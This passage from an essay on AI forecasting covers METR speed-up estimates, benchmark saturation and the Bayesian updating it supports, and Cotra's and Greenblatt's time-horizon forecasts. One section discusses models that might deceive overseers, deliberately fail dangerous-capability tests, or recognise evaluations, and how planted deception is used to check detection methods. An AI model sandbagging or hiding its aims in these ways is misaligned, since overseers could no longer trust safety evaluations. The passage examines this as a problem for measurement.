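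METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times from AI alone. This may be higher than the 1.35 estimate because AI also helps people with the work they lead, or because one of the estimates is wrong. METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The two figures are uncertain enough that they may not conflict, and both indicate that the pace has increased.

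### Deception, which has no headline test

There is no widely accepted benchmark for whether a model would deceive its overseers. The Turing test measures only whether a model can pass as human. Overseers worry more about a model that, without being told to, hides its abilities or aims from the people who train it.

Skill at deceiving overseers, like skill at the Turing test, could grow without anyone aiming for it as models get better at planning and understanding people. No public benchmark would measure the change, so forecasters would have no trend to extrapolate and no record of past errors to correct.

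Deception also undermines other tests. In the third row of the earlier table, dangerous models fail on purpose half the time. A failed test then lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 6%, but it would lower it to 0.7% if models never failed on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists three relevant limits of its analysis: models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, abilities might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise evaluations more often than the company can detect.

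Without a benchmark, that report relies on a series of claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that its experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely. The report also draws on training processes that researchers designed to produce misaligned models. This resembles how researchers trained an adversary to expose the flaw in KataGo.

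An adversary in Go knows whether it has won, but researchers looking for deception in a model know the right answer only when they planted the deception themselves. They can then check whether their methods detect it, but they cannot check for deception that arose on its own in some other form. Success at finding planted deception is therefore good evidence about the methods but weaker evidence about the next model.

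Without a headline test, companies have no public score to advertise, so they have less reason to tune their models to the questions, as happened with ImageNet and SWE-bench. A less prominent measure may therefore stay informative for longer. But in Steinhardt's forecasting contest, progress fell behind the forecasts on the benchmark closest to safety. If the same holds for detecting deception, the ability to deceive could improve faster than the ability to notice it.

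### Should early saturation shorten forecasts?

When a test saturates sooner than expected, forecasters need a harder test, but they can also treat the date as evidence about the pace of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks slow and fast progress are equally likely, and that a new test has a 20% chance of saturating within a year if progress is slow and a 60% chance if it is fast. If the test saturates within the year, the forecaster should raise the probability of fast progress from 50% to 75% and move forecasts earlier for every ability that depends on general progress.

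This argument still works after a test is saturated, because the surprise comes from how long the test lasted, which is known even when the final scores are uninformative. The argument is stronger for a test, such as FrontierMath Tier 4, whose makers expected it to last a long time.

A test can also saturate early because it was badly made or contaminated, or because models trained on similar questions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the test is faulty in one of these ways, and that a faulty test has an 80% chance of saturating within the year in either world. Early saturation then raises the probability of the fast world only to 63%. Checking the answer key therefore matters for forecasts as well as scores, because it affects how much weight early saturation should get.

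On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because the interval around it was wide, but she decided that, with ten more months of progress to come, her January forecast was implausibly low. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

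Forecasters can revise too far as well. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical average but didn't include the very large jumps he had considered possible, so he moved his forecast later. Forecasts should move both ways with the evidence, and tests that last longer than expected get far less comment than those that saturate early.

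The strongest reason for caution is that companies train most heavily on tasks a computer can check, so tests of those tasks saturate first. Their saturation is better evidence about checkable work than about judgement. This still matters for safety because much of cyber attack and a good part of AI research consist of tasks with checkable results. Forecasts in these areas should change the most when tests saturate. Early saturation elsewhere is weaker evidence about deception, or about whether models can help untrained people with laboratory work.

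By late November 2026, the longest published time horizon was about 40 hours, or one work week. That was at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below her revised guess, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and companies had more capable models that METR had not added to its chart.
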